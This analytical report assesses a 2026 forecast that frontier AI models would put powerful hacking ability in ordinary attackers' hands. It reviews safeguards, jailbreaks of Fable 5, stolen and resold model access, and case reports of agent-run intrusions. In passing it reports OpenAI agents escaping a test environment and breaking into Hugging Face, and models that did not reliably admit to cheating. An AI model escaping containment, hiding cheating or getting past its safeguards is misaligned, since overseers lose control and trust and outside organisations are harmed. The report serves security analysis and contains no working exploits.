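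The blog's best objection is that the flaws were of familiar types. Static analysers, which search code for known patterns of error without running it, have found such flaws in similar products for more than twenty years. If one could have found the same flaws, Palo Alto's results are no evidence of a leap in ability. But a flaw of a familiar type can still be hard to find in a particular program, and these had survived whatever checks a large security company already made. Neither Palo Alto nor flyingpenguin reported running a good static analyser on the same code, which would be needed to settle the matter.

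This has little bearing on the case Arora made in his essay, since he had described something much like a large collection of ordinary mistakes in a security company's products. The company's April guide is harder to defend because it called the improvement a "quantum leap".

Flyingpenguin made mistakes too. It counted all 26 CVEs as AI findings, though the company had credited AI with only a majority of them, and it misreported the time estimate in the April guide. It also accused Anthropic's partners of exaggerating the threat to sell protection against it. The partners did have an interest in exaggerating, but that does not explain the results from AISI, which had no products to sell.

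### The flaw that attackers found first

The flaw that Palo Alto did label critical, CVE-2026-0300, was in a login portal on its firewalls and let an attacker take full control of them without a password. According to flyingpenguin, Unit 42 recorded the first attempt on 9 April, two days after the company began testing Mythos, and the attackers succeeded about a week later. Unit 42 thought they were probably working for a government. Palo Alto disclosed the flaw on 5 May, and the American government gave its civilian agencies until 9 May to deal with it. The agencies had to find other protection until the patch came out on 13 May, the day the company announced the results of its scan.

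Palo Alto did not credit AI with finding this vulnerability or include it among the 26. Its statement that attackers were not using any of the 26 could therefore be true even though an attack on its firewalls had begun a month earlier.

Flyingpenguin concluded that the AI scan had missed the month's most important flaw. That is possible, but the attackers already had an exploit only two days into the testing of Mythos, and the company did not say whether the models had examined the portal's code before 5 May. If they had examined it and found nothing, that would be a serious failure. If they had not reached it yet, the case shows only that scanning 130 products takes time and that an attacker can be lucky, or well informed, about where to look.

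There is also no public evidence that the attackers used AI. A capable group could find a critical zero-day in a leading firewall without AI, so the discovery of such flaws in 2026 is not by itself a sign that Arora's forecast was coming true.

### Whether people still have to check

The researcher Ari Herbert-Voss argued at the security conference Black Hat Asia that people were still needed to validate what the models found. This would limit Arora's forecast, because a lone attacker with thousands of unconfirmed findings would need expertise or colleagues to sort through them.

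In the spring, good evidence supported him. Anthropic had people check Mythos's most serious findings before reporting them, and Palo Alto's results had depended on its engineers. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* that frontier models other than Mythos could identify vulnerabilities, but that turning a vulnerability into a working exploit was "not an automated process".

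A working exploit shows that a vulnerability is real, so once models could write exploits reliably, they could check much of their own work. In the July tests, the best American models produced a full exploit in just under half the tasks. Goryachev (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of this skill, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and had found two new zero-days during OpenAI's own testing. Without any advice, both Astra models tested their own ideas on Zero Energy and discarded those that failed.

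Herbert-Voss's argument has held up better for defenders than for attackers. A company still has to decide how urgent a real flaw is and test the patch. Someone also has to check that the model has not cheated, and AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked. An attacker can skip most of this work, because a login that opens the research network is useful to them however the model got it.

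## How soon the capability reached ordinary buyers

By 30 September 2026 anyone with a credit card could buy a model of the kind Arora had warned about. OpenAI put one on general sale about four weeks after his essay, and Anthropic followed in June. But both companies restricted public use of these models for cybersecurity, and lifted the restrictions only for vetted customers. Attackers without that approval had to get round the safeguards, use a less capable open-weight model or buy stolen access. Each of these was possible to some degree, so Arora was right that the models would be on sale but only partly right that buyers could use them for attacks.

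### What was on sale

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, through Project Glasswing |
| Late April | GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards |
| Early May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted members of Trusted Access for Cyber |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | The public, with safeguards |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Selected Glasswing partners |
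| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody |
| 1 July | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5) and vetted users (Mythos 5) |

In April, Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos widely. It would charge Glasswing members $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once they had used up $100 million in free credits, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Mythos #2*. But by 28 May it was promising a release in "the coming weeks", as the security company ZeroFox noted. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement of Mythos, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. *Behold Mythos!* lists subscription plans among the ways to use it, so a buyer needed only what Arora had mentioned.

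Fable 5 was Anthropic's first Mythos-class model for the general public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). But GPT-5.5 arguably brought similar capability to the public earlier. Its results on AISI's simulated company network were indistinguishable from those of the original Mythos. Microsoft's annual security report names the two as the first models to show the potential to run complex attacks on their own, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns*. On that view, ordinary buyers had the capability about a month after Arora wrote that it would come "soon".

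OpenAI was already vetting security users before Mythos appeared. *Mythos enters the chat* (Watkins, 2026) reports that the company started Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, the week before Palo Alto Networks revised its forecast, according to Entrepreneur's *Companies Only Have 3-5 Months to Outpace AI-Driven Cyberattacks*.

Anthropic's two best models were then unavailable for almost three weeks. The American Commerce Department imposed export controls on them on 12 June, and they returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order concerned use by foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. Garfinkle reported that the government first allowed a small number of vetted American users to use Mythos again, and later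 selected users in 15 other countries. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If the period Arora gave had ended in mid-June, Anthropic's record would have been evidence against his prediction.

In early September Anthropic was still limiting Mythos 5.1, the next version, to vetted partners and customers, as Constellation Research's *Cybersecurity vendors ride Mythos-inspired spending wave* noted. By then Fable 5 had been on sale to the public without interruption for two months.

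### On sale but locked

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. For Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the safeguards in selected areas and gave access to a limited group of defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. In Fable 5, programs called classifiers check users' requests and send some about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, VKTR reported.

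Anthropic found that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anyone who could get Fable 5 to do the same could quickly attack machines whose owners had not yet installed the patch.

An attacker who triggers the classifiers still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which was the strongest model Anthropic sold to the public before Fable 5. On average, the earlier Opus 4.6 had completed half of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack. How useful the fallback is to an attacker therefore depends on how well Opus 4.8's own safeguards work.

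Anthropic said the safeguards came into play in less than 5% of sessions. This is a reasonable measure of how often they interrupt customers, but it is almost no help in estimating how many attackers they stop. Suppose 1,000 of every million sessions are attempted attacks and the classifiers flag 49,000 innocent ones. They would then flag 5% of all sessions if they caught every attack and 4.9% if they caught none.

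Even with better engineering, classifiers may also be unable to tell a company testing its own server from a criminal attacking somebody else's, because both can make the same request in the same words. Vetting avoids this problem by checking the customer instead. Axios reported that OpenAI had a similar arrangement, giving unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

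The events of June are the best public evidence on whether the safeguards held. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or get round its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*. The government acted three days after Fable 5 went on sale. If an outsider had really jailbroken a Mythos-class model in that time, the capability Arora warned about was available to anyone who knew the method.

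CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* gives a less alarming account. It traces the order to an Amazon threat intelligence report and adds that older Claude models and Chinese open-source models could already do what Amazon described. If so, the jailbreak may have unlocked only abilities that attackers could get elsewhere. That would weaken the case for withdrawing Fable 5, and it would make the jailbreak poor evidence that the public had gained the full abilities of Mythos. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published enough to show how much the jailbreak helped.

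ZeroFox expected that, even with Mythos on public sale, only established groups with research experience would be able to exploit it fully in the near term. Palo Alto Networks' experience in May supports this, since its engineers had to build special software and supply a lot of context before the models gave reliable results. The argument became less convincing later in the year, when OpenAI's newest models took over a well-protected test network without advice from anyone.

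When Arora wrote in March 2026, attackers could already afford to use an AI model, but they did not yet have one that could finish a simulated attack on a company. The British NCSC put the cost of a full attempt at about £65 in early 2026, according to longform.social. That is close to the $85 AISI reported for Opus 4.6, so the two figures probably describe the same test.

### Open-weight models

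Classifiers and vetting do not restrict someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, and that person can also train it further on material the developer left out. An open-weight model as capable as Mythos would therefore have confirmed Arora's forecast most fully.

When one would appear depends on how far open-weight models are behind. Microsoft put the lag at seven months for orchestrating attacks, which means combining many steps into one operation. CyberScoop gave six to eight months for open-source models in general, and AISI had estimated four to seven for cyber tasks in July. These figures can be applied to Mythos, counting from its announcement on 7 April:

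| Estimate of the lag | When an open-weight equal of Mythos would appear |
|---|---|
| AISI: four to seven months | 7 August to 7 November |
| CyberScoop: six to eight months | 7 October to 7 December |
| Microsoft: seven months | 7 November |

Arora's deadline of 30 September falls within AISI's range but before the other two. It would have looked riskier in March, because AISI estimated that the lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A lag of that length would have pointed to a date between October and the following February.

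The lag also varied by task, so no single number describes it well. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got through AISI's simulated network once in July, only three months after Mythos, but it was still far behind at writing exploits. By the end of September, attackers had nearly caught up at getting through neglected networks, but not at writing new exploits.

Some people outside the security companies thought the gap had already closed. In July, Eoyang's *Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?* listed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, alongside Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 as models with a tremendous ability to find unknown vulnerabilities. Eoyang used to be in charge of cyber policy at the Pentagon, so the opinion is informed, but the article cites no test comparing the four models. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 stalled before the end of the simulated attack. Both assessments could be right,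 because finding a flaw in code is only one part of taking over a network.

Moonshot released a much stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. The weights came out five weeks after Arora's window closed and nearly seven months after the announcement of Mythos. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

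The precaution doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only a small part of the model's improvement over the previous version. Anyone can also try to restore the lost 9.5 points with further training, which may be much cheaper than building such a model from scratch. Without a score for Mythos on the same test, there is no way to tell whether Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was clearly a better tool for an attacker than any model Moonshot had offered during the six-month window.

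### Stolen and resold access

Criminals could use AI models without being legitimate customers. Google and its subsidiary Mandiant found underground shops reselling stolen access to AI models, including frontier and jailbroken ones, for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* describes how attackers supply this access. They break into a company's cloud account and run up charges on its AI service, sometimes more than $100,000 in a day. In the worst cases, the charges reached $1 million before the company stopped them.

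AISI reported that a full-length attempt with Opus 4.6 cost $85. At that price, $1 million would pay for almost 12,000 attempts. The thieves may have sold much of the stolen computing to people who wanted cheap help with ordinary work, so the losses don't measure the number of attacks. But they show that a determined criminal could get a lot of computing without a credit card in their own name.

The top price of $25 was not an obvious bargain, since Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Buyers who paid it presumably wanted anonymity, or a model whose safeguards somebody had already bypassed. Requests from a stolen account for an ordinary public model would still pass through the developer's classifiers, and the developer could still close the account. In one case the victim revoked the stolen credentials after about 24 hours, but the thieves had already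 made millions of requests.

Stealing access to an unlocked model would be more valuable, and there were more places to steal it from after Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing from about 50 organisations to about 200 in June. Restricting access depends on every partner keeping its logins safe, which becomes harder as the programme grows. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance of losing a working login over some period, the chance of at least one loss would rise from 39% with 50 organisations to 87% with 200. The 1% is only an illustration, and Anthropic could notice and close a misused account.

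Some attackers used their victims' own AI tools. In August 2025, seven months before Arora's essay, malware called s1ngularity looked for AI coding assistants on infected machines and used them to search for passwords and other secrets. It leaked about 2,000 secrets from 225 victims, according to Microsoft. The models were much weaker then, and the attacker didn't have to pay for a subscription.

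### How the forecasts compare

Between March and May, Palo Alto Networks produced four estimates of the timing, counting one that Unit 42 recalled later. In June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) added another. Six senior officials, two of them American, signed the agencies' paper, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026).

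| Date | Who | What would happen | By when | Basis given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | Arora | Sophisticated attacks get easier, and a "dream weapon" is on sale to anyone | 30 September | None |
| April | Unit 42, as recalled in August | Attackers have the capabilities of Mythos | April 2027 | None reported |
| 17 April | Palo Alto Networks | Models with deep cyber capabilities become "commonplace" | 17 October | Early tests of Mythos and OpenAI's models |
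| 13 May | Palo Alto Networks | AI-driven exploits start to become "the new norm" | 13 August to 13 October | Further tests |
| 22 June | Five Eyes agencies | Frontier models exceed expectations and transform attack and defence | "Months" | None |

None of them published a calculation. The company's tests are good evidence that the models were strong, but they don't show how long other developers would take to match them or how soon criminals would get hold of the resulting models. In April, Palo Alto Networks said it expected the capabilities to spread through similar advances from other leading laboratories, from Chinese developers and in open-source models, and it expected attackers to find gaps in the safeguards. These expectations were reasonable, and much of what it predicted came true, but they don't justify an estimate of six months rather than four or ten.

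Lee Klarich, the company's chief product and technology officer, wrote the May estimate. It was also harder to check than the April one, because deciding when AI-driven exploits have begun to be "the new norm" requires a count of exploits, knowledge of which ones involved AI and an agreed threshold, none of which Klarich gave.

At a briefing in August, Unit 42 staff recalled having predicted in April that attackers would have the capabilities of Mythos within a year, Kapko reported. In the same month, Klarich's guide had predicted that such models would be commonplace within six months. Sam Rubin of Unit 42 told reporters that "here we are five months later" and the early waves had arrived. That is alarmingly early by the one-year estimate but roughly on time by the six-month one, although the two estimates are compatible.

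The Five Eyes statement was the vaguest of the five, and news organisations reported it as more definite than it was. The agencies wrote that they anticipated frontier models exceeding the industry's expectations, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." CyberScoop took this to mean that advanced hacking capabilities would be broadly available to the public within the year. Scripps News took it to mean that models able to overwhelm government and business defences were months away. The agencies wrote neither, and elsewhere in the statement they said adversaries were already using AI to move faster.

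Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) noted that the statement gave few details. The agencies may have had classified evidence, but they did not cite any. Their signatures show that five governments took the danger seriously, but the statement only weakly supports Arora's date, because "months" could mean two or twenty.

The vague timing did little harm to the agencies' advice. They told leaders to install patches faster, replace unsupported systems, limit access and rehearse for a breach, and acknowledged that none of this was new. These steps were wise whether the models arrived in August or the following spring. But a company deciding whether to interrupt other work and spend heavily before the end of September needed a much better estimate than anyone gave it.

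Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, responded to the statement with a more testable forecast, telling CyberScoop that China was "just months, if not now weeks" from matching American frontier capabilities. Kimi K3's results the following month were more consistent with months than weeks.

### Arora's own verdict

Arora spoke as though his forecast had mostly come true before the six months were up. On an earnings call at the start of September, he said open-source models were "now already able to compete with the capabilities of Mythos", according to Constellation Research. This went further than his essay, which did not mention open-source models.

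He added that "if that happens, and this capability becomes commonplace", companies would have a short time to deal with their old security problems. So he seems to have thought that the models existed but were not yet commonplace. At that point, his original window had a month left and his company's April window had six weeks left.

His claim about open models was fair if he meant finding vulnerabilities, where Eoyang had reached the same opinion, but too strong if he meant carrying out attacks. Kimi K3 had been well behind in exploits in the July tests, and Moonshot did not publish the weights of its stronger model until two months after the call. Open models were already useful to defenders, too. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM 5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July.

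Around 1 November, Arora wrote on the social network X that attacks "will accelerate". In mid-November he was more relaxed about AI in general. Morganbesser reports in *AI leaders helping drive ‘unnaturally negative’ narrative, Palo Alto Networks CEO says* that he complained that AI company leaders were themselves helping to create an "unnaturally negative" view of the technology. The complaint was odd from someone who had written about a hacker's dream weapon in March, although he had always argued that AI would also be part of the defence.

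He still thought old software was in danger. Morganbesser reported him saying that the bad software of the past 50 years was "now going to be found out", and he warned that companies might have to take systems offline while they hurried to patch them. He expected no quick solution and thought people would have to "grind" their way through. He had made a similar point in his essay about years of neglected weaknesses, but he no longer attached a deadline to it.

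## Case reports: can one person now do a team's work?

Arora was probably right that one person can now run a campaign that once took a team. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes a French-speaking hacktivist, apparently working alone, who targeted 42 organisations in the spring of 2026 and got into at least 14. Most other cases are weaker evidence because the attackers belonged to a group, they failed to get what they wanted, or investigators did not explain how they knew that the attacker acted alone.

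The comparison with a team is usually the least certain part of a case report. Logs can show when an attack started, what the attacker did and which steps an AI agent carried out. But investigators have to estimate from experience how many people the attack would have taken without AI, because nobody has run the same attack with and without it.

### Two reports from before the essay

In August 2025, seven months before Arora's essay, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its AI coding tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. The criminal used the model to help break in, choose which data to take and decide how much to demand. If one person ran the whole campaign, what Arora described had already happened.

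Anthropic could see what the criminal asked Claude to do, so it had good evidence of the AI's part in the work. It had weaker evidence of how many people took part, because several people can share an account and a developer cannot see what its customers do without using its model.

Anthropic reported a second operation that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them, and estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

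That percentage covers only the tactical work, the steps of the intrusions themselves, so it doesn't show that a team of ten could shrink to one or two. Somebody also had to build the system that controlled the agents, choose the targets and make sense of the stolen information. Anthropic called the operation well resourced and professionally coordinated, so the group probably had specialists for these jobs. A criminal working alone would need all of those specialists' skills, even if the hours were manageable. The case is therefore good evidence that AI can take over a lot of labour, but it does little to show that someone without a government's support could organise the rest.

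### A ransom attack in under ten hours

The most detailed account of an AI-run intrusion since Arora's essay came from his own company. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2 September 2026) describes a Unit 42 investigation of an attacker who used AI agents to take over much of a company's network and then demanded a ransom.

The attacker got in through an internet-facing part of the company's systems, and an agent mapped the network behind it. Other agents searched the company's code for passwords programmers had left in it. Some of these passwords gave access to the system that stored the company's most important credentials, and with those the attacker had full administrative control. The attacker then misused the company's software-building tools to obtain keys to its cloud services. Those keys let the attacker run further work on the victim's AI service, at the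 victim's expense.

All this took less than ten hours. The agents read the results of each step and adjusted their plans, while a person set the objectives and made the important decisions. The attacker did not need a new zero-day or exceptional hacking skill, which fits Arora's view that the weaknesses attackers use "are not hard to find". But Cruz and colleagues attributed the speed to the attacker's skill at using AI agents, so the case is weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

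In one step that failed, the attacker tried to plant backdoors in the files that define the company's cloud systems, but a company rule blocked unreviewed changes to the main copy of its code. An agent's speed is little help against such a rule, because the agent still has to wait for somebody to approve the change.

#### What the attacker told Unit 42

Some of the account comes from the attacker, who told Unit 42 during the ransom negotiations that the attack had used frontier models and agent software built for attacks. The attacker had a reason to exaggerate, since a victim who thinks the attacker is powerful may pay sooner. But Unit 42 also found requests going to several AI models at once and files that agents had used to pass information to each other, and it was highly confident that AI had written some of the scripts.

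Cruz and colleagues give much stronger evidence of what the AI did than of how many people were behind it. They refer to "a human attacker" but do not explain why Unit 42 ruled out a group. The person who negotiates a ransom may not be the one who carried out the intrusion, and the attacker could have bought the agent software from somebody else.

Unit 42 called the crime a ransomware attack in one version of *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* and a ransom attack in another. "Ransom" fits better, because neither version mentions the attacker locking the victim's files.

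#### Ten days or two weeks

Sam Rubin of Unit 42 had apparently described the same case to reporters a week earlier, with different details. Kapko's figures come from that briefing.

| | Press briefing, 26 August | Written account, 2 September |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Less than 10 hours | Less than 10 hours |
| Count of 50 | 50 applications, plus other weaknesses | More than 50 techniques |
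| Time without AI | At least 10 days | Around two weeks |
| Who would have done it | Not stated | Several "red teams" |

The two time estimates may be the same, since two weeks contain ten working days. The two counts of 50 are harder to reconcile. The techniques are entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and the number an attacker uses doesn't determine how many applications are attacked. Both counts may be right, but the written account is the safer source for the techniques because it lists some of them.

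The last row matters most for Arora's claim. Red teams do much the same job as penetration testers, but News Anyway's *AI-Powered Script Kiddies Now Match State-Sponsored Hackers, Unit 42 Warns* (2026) instead gives two weeks as the usual time for a single penetration testing team. Unit 42 did not say how many people it had in mind. If it meant three teams of three, working eight hours a day for ten days, they would have worked 720 hours in total. If it meant a single tester, that person would have worked 80 hours, and the AI would have saved one person a lot of time but not replaced a team.

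Ten hours is also not especially fast, since the fastest quarter of thefts in Unit 42's 2025 cases took 72 minutes or less. Those thieves probably took what they could find quickly and left, while this attacker worked through the company's code, stored credentials, cloud services and AI tools. The attack's breadth is better evidence of a team's work than its speed.

The agents also set up several overlapping ways for the attacker to get back in, and could maintain and test them all at once. Without AI, a person working alone would have to work on them one at a time, and defenders might close the first before the last was ready, so an attacker would once have wanted colleagues to help.

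The comparison may also overstate the AI's advantage. On the attacker's instructions, an agent left behind an 80-page audit of the company's security, describing dozens of weaknesses that the attack had exploited. Human testers can spend days writing such a report for a client. If Unit 42 included that time in its two weeks, it counted work that most thieves would never do.

### An extortionist who could not collect

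In early July, the cloud security company Sysdig reported what it believed to be the first extortion attack run entirely by an AI model. It named the attacker JADEPUFFER. Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER* quotes Sysdig calling the attack "a complete extortion operation driven end-to-end by a large language model".

The agent got in through a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. A patch had been available since April 2025, but the victim had not installed it. The agent then collected credentials and moved to a second server that held a database. It encrypted 1,342 configuration entries, deleted the originals and left a ransom note, according to The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation*.

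Sysdig's best evidence that an AI model was doing the work was how quickly it fixed a failed login. The agent tried to log in with an administrator account it had just created, and failed. Within 31 seconds it had diagnosed the mistake, deleted the account and made one that worked. A person would probably have taken longer. The code also contained comments explaining the agent's choices, and human attackers seldom write such comments.

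This shows that nobody typed the correction, but a person could still have chosen the victim and started the agent. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* reported that the AI did not carry out every step. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel also thought a person was still directing the model, and that this person looked distinctly unskilled (Scholes, 2026, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*).

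The ransom note supports his view. It gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example in developer documentation, and the model had probably reproduced it from its training data. The agent displayed the decryption key once and never saved it. The attacker therefore could not receive the ransom or restore the data.

Biometric Update's *Agentic ransomware attacks show LLM ‘narrating its own intent the entire way’* quotes Sysdig's conclusion that the skill needed to run ransomware had dropped to "whatever it costs to run an agent". That is true of the destruction, since an unskilled person with an agent could apparently wreck a database that its owner had left unpatched. But a ransomware gang also needs to collect payments and persuade victims that paying will get their files back. This attacker managed neither, so the case is poor evidence that one person could replace a gang.

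The evidence also comes from one company. The Decoder noted that neither the victim nor the police nor any other security firm had confirmed Sysdig's account, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks. Microsoft later reported seeing a small number of AI-run intrusions with some of the same features, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI's own agents, rather than a lone criminal, carried out the break-in at Hugging Face that month after escaping from a test environment.

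### A lone hacktivist and some larger groups

Anthropic's September report covers attacks the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attacker most like the one in Arora's essay was a hacktivist whose victims included political parties, news organisations and think tanks in Europe.

This attacker used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and took over at least four sites with it. Several agents did reconnaissance, reviewed code and checked findings from different AI models. The attacker took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, including people's political opinions. Other stolen material included a mailbox of 15,000 messages, details of party donors, and applications from students, some of whom were children.

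The attacker then built a search engine for the stolen data and loaded it with tens of millions of records, many of them from breaches by other people. Anyone who found it on the dark web could look up supporters of a political movement by name. A project like this might ordinarily need a database specialist and a couple of programmers, as well as whoever stole the data. Anthropic concluded that one person had built the whole platform.

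Anthropic's wording about the break-ins is less consistent. The company refers to "a single French-speaking actor", but the heading of the same case uses the plural "hacktivists", and in security reports an "actor" can be a group. The attacker was also using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, not an ordinary account with a name and a payment card behind it. Anthropic may have had good reasons for thinking the attacker was one person, but it did not publish them.

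Even so, this case supports Arora's warning better than the ransom attack does, because it involved many victims and the AI did several kinds of work. The campaign relied on stolen keys for a month. If all 14 break-ins happened in that month, the attacker got into a new organisation about every two days while also writing software and sorting the data. A very capable hacker might have managed that without AI, but most would have needed help or a lot more time.

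#### Criminals who shared the work

Some of the largest thefts Anthropic found were by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another intrusion, an attacker used one token stolen from a developer to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

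Another operator, who was responsible for several break-ins, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Neither one person nor a criminal team of realistic size could read that much code. But a simple program can search for passwords without AI, so the number of apps is weaker evidence of AI's contribution than it first seems.

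The affiliates used their own tools and methods, but Anthropic concluded that they were part of the same operation. They may have supplied each other with stolen credentials, buyers or advice. Their cases suggest that each member of a gang can now do more, which is slightly different from the change Arora described. A gang could get smaller as a result, or keep all its members and rob more companies.

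Anthropic also noticed that the people directing the attacks often did not understand the systems they were stealing from. They gave the AI a general goal, such as finding customer data, and left it to work out how. This is the strongest evidence in the report that AI supplied knowledge as well as labour. Previously, a criminal who had never used a company's database software would have had to study it or find someone who knew it.

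#### Students and spies

A Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha and including two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. Its agents searched security products and network equipment for flaws around the clock, and one of these efforts produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The case is weaker support for Arora than it would be if two inexperienced students had done the work of a professional research laboratory on their own. One of them had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, and both were part of a team that ran several projects at once.

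A Russian operation used agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. If they had, the agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. Anthropic linked the operation to a group that other researchers associate with the Russian state so, like the Chinese campaign of 2025, it is weak evidence about what lone attackers can do.

Attackers using AI did not always get what they wanted. One Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its access keys, then tried similar methods on about 30 other AI companies in four days. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach it failed.

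In these hacking cases, the attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no such misuse of Fable or of Mythos-class models, which it attributed partly to their safeguards. If the hacktivist really worked alone, one person could already do a team's work with the older models, without the new ones Arora was warning about.

Anthropic went further, arguing that AI gives other attackers capabilities that once belonged only to governments. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, said that government-backed hackers still had an edge in long, sophisticated operations against particular targets. The hacktivist's record is compatible with Costello's view. Getting into 14 of 42 organisations is a lot for one person, but breaking into a think tank's website doesn't help a spy who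 needs a particular ministry's files.

### From a patch to an attack

In September, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. Its closest example was from the second quarter, when an attacker took over an organisation's cloud systems and used them to steal thousands of credentials from others. The attacker used AI to plan, build and run the campaign in less than six hours, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). AI agents scanned for weaknesses and dealt with technical problems by themselves.

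Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes a more autonomous system called exploit_agent, which Google found on a server that its owner had left exposed to the internet. When the makers of popular web software released a patch, the system compared the code before and after, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it, all without needing human approval.

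This would replace a specialist many criminals could not afford. A gang that could not turn a patch into a working exploit had to wait for someone else to publish or sell one. A person still had to set up the system and decide what it should attack. Google's evidence suggests the operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

Google has not shown how well the system worked. The server also held data stolen from victims, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* pointed out that Google did not say how many victims there were or establish that any of the system's exploits had led to the theft. The server also had tools for guessing passwords, which could have let the attacker in without a new exploit. Other tools removed different intruders' backdoors, so some victims may have been easy to break into anyway.

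Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, was more definite. She told Information Age that this was the first attacker Google had identified automating the whole sequence to gain unauthorised access to organisations. She may have had evidence that Google did not publish. But a comment on the server called the system a "pilot", which suggests its owner was still trying it out.

In the same period, other people's AI-written exploits often failed. Help Net Security reported that hundreds of exploits that did not work appeared online after patches for two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, came out on 21 October. Defenders had to check them all, whereas the owner of an automated system can let it discard its own failures.

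Google did not say whether exploit_agent belonged to one person or to a group. Fewer attackers will have to build such systems, though, because open-source agents made for penetration testers are free to download. Someone working alone can now start with software that took other people months to write. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of these agents since at least August against banks, hospitals, government bodies and other organisations.

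### Campaigns handed to an agent

Unit 42's November study covers more than ten campaigns between July and September. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, found that attackers used agents to carry out intrusions across several kinds of system, but with standard tools. According to Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, the attackers in every campaign first got in conventionally, through a vulnerable web application, and then handed the work to an agent.

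The attack in which an agent ran about 800 commands in 140 minutes was spread over two days. Another campaign lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands. One person could enter either number of commands without a team. At a human attacker's typical gap of 23.9 seconds between commands, 800 would take a little over five hours and 8,000 would take about 53 hours, or about a week at eight hours a day.

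That calculation slightly underestimates the time a human would need, because a person would also stop to think and would sometimes take much longer than the typical gap. But it suggests that an agent working on one victim mainly saves its owner time. The agent replaces colleagues only when the owner uses the saved time to attack other organisations, or when the agent does something the owner could not.

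Attacking more organisations does not guarantee success either. In another Unit 42 case, an attacker went after more than 460 targets using both agents and manual work. When the first attempts failed, an agent looked up known vulnerabilities and chose more promising ones. IT Brew reported that Unit 42 could confirm only three break-ins, less than 1% of the targets, though there may have been others. The hacktivist got into a third of their targets, and the contrast suggests that the choice of victims and the attacker's skill still matter a great deal.

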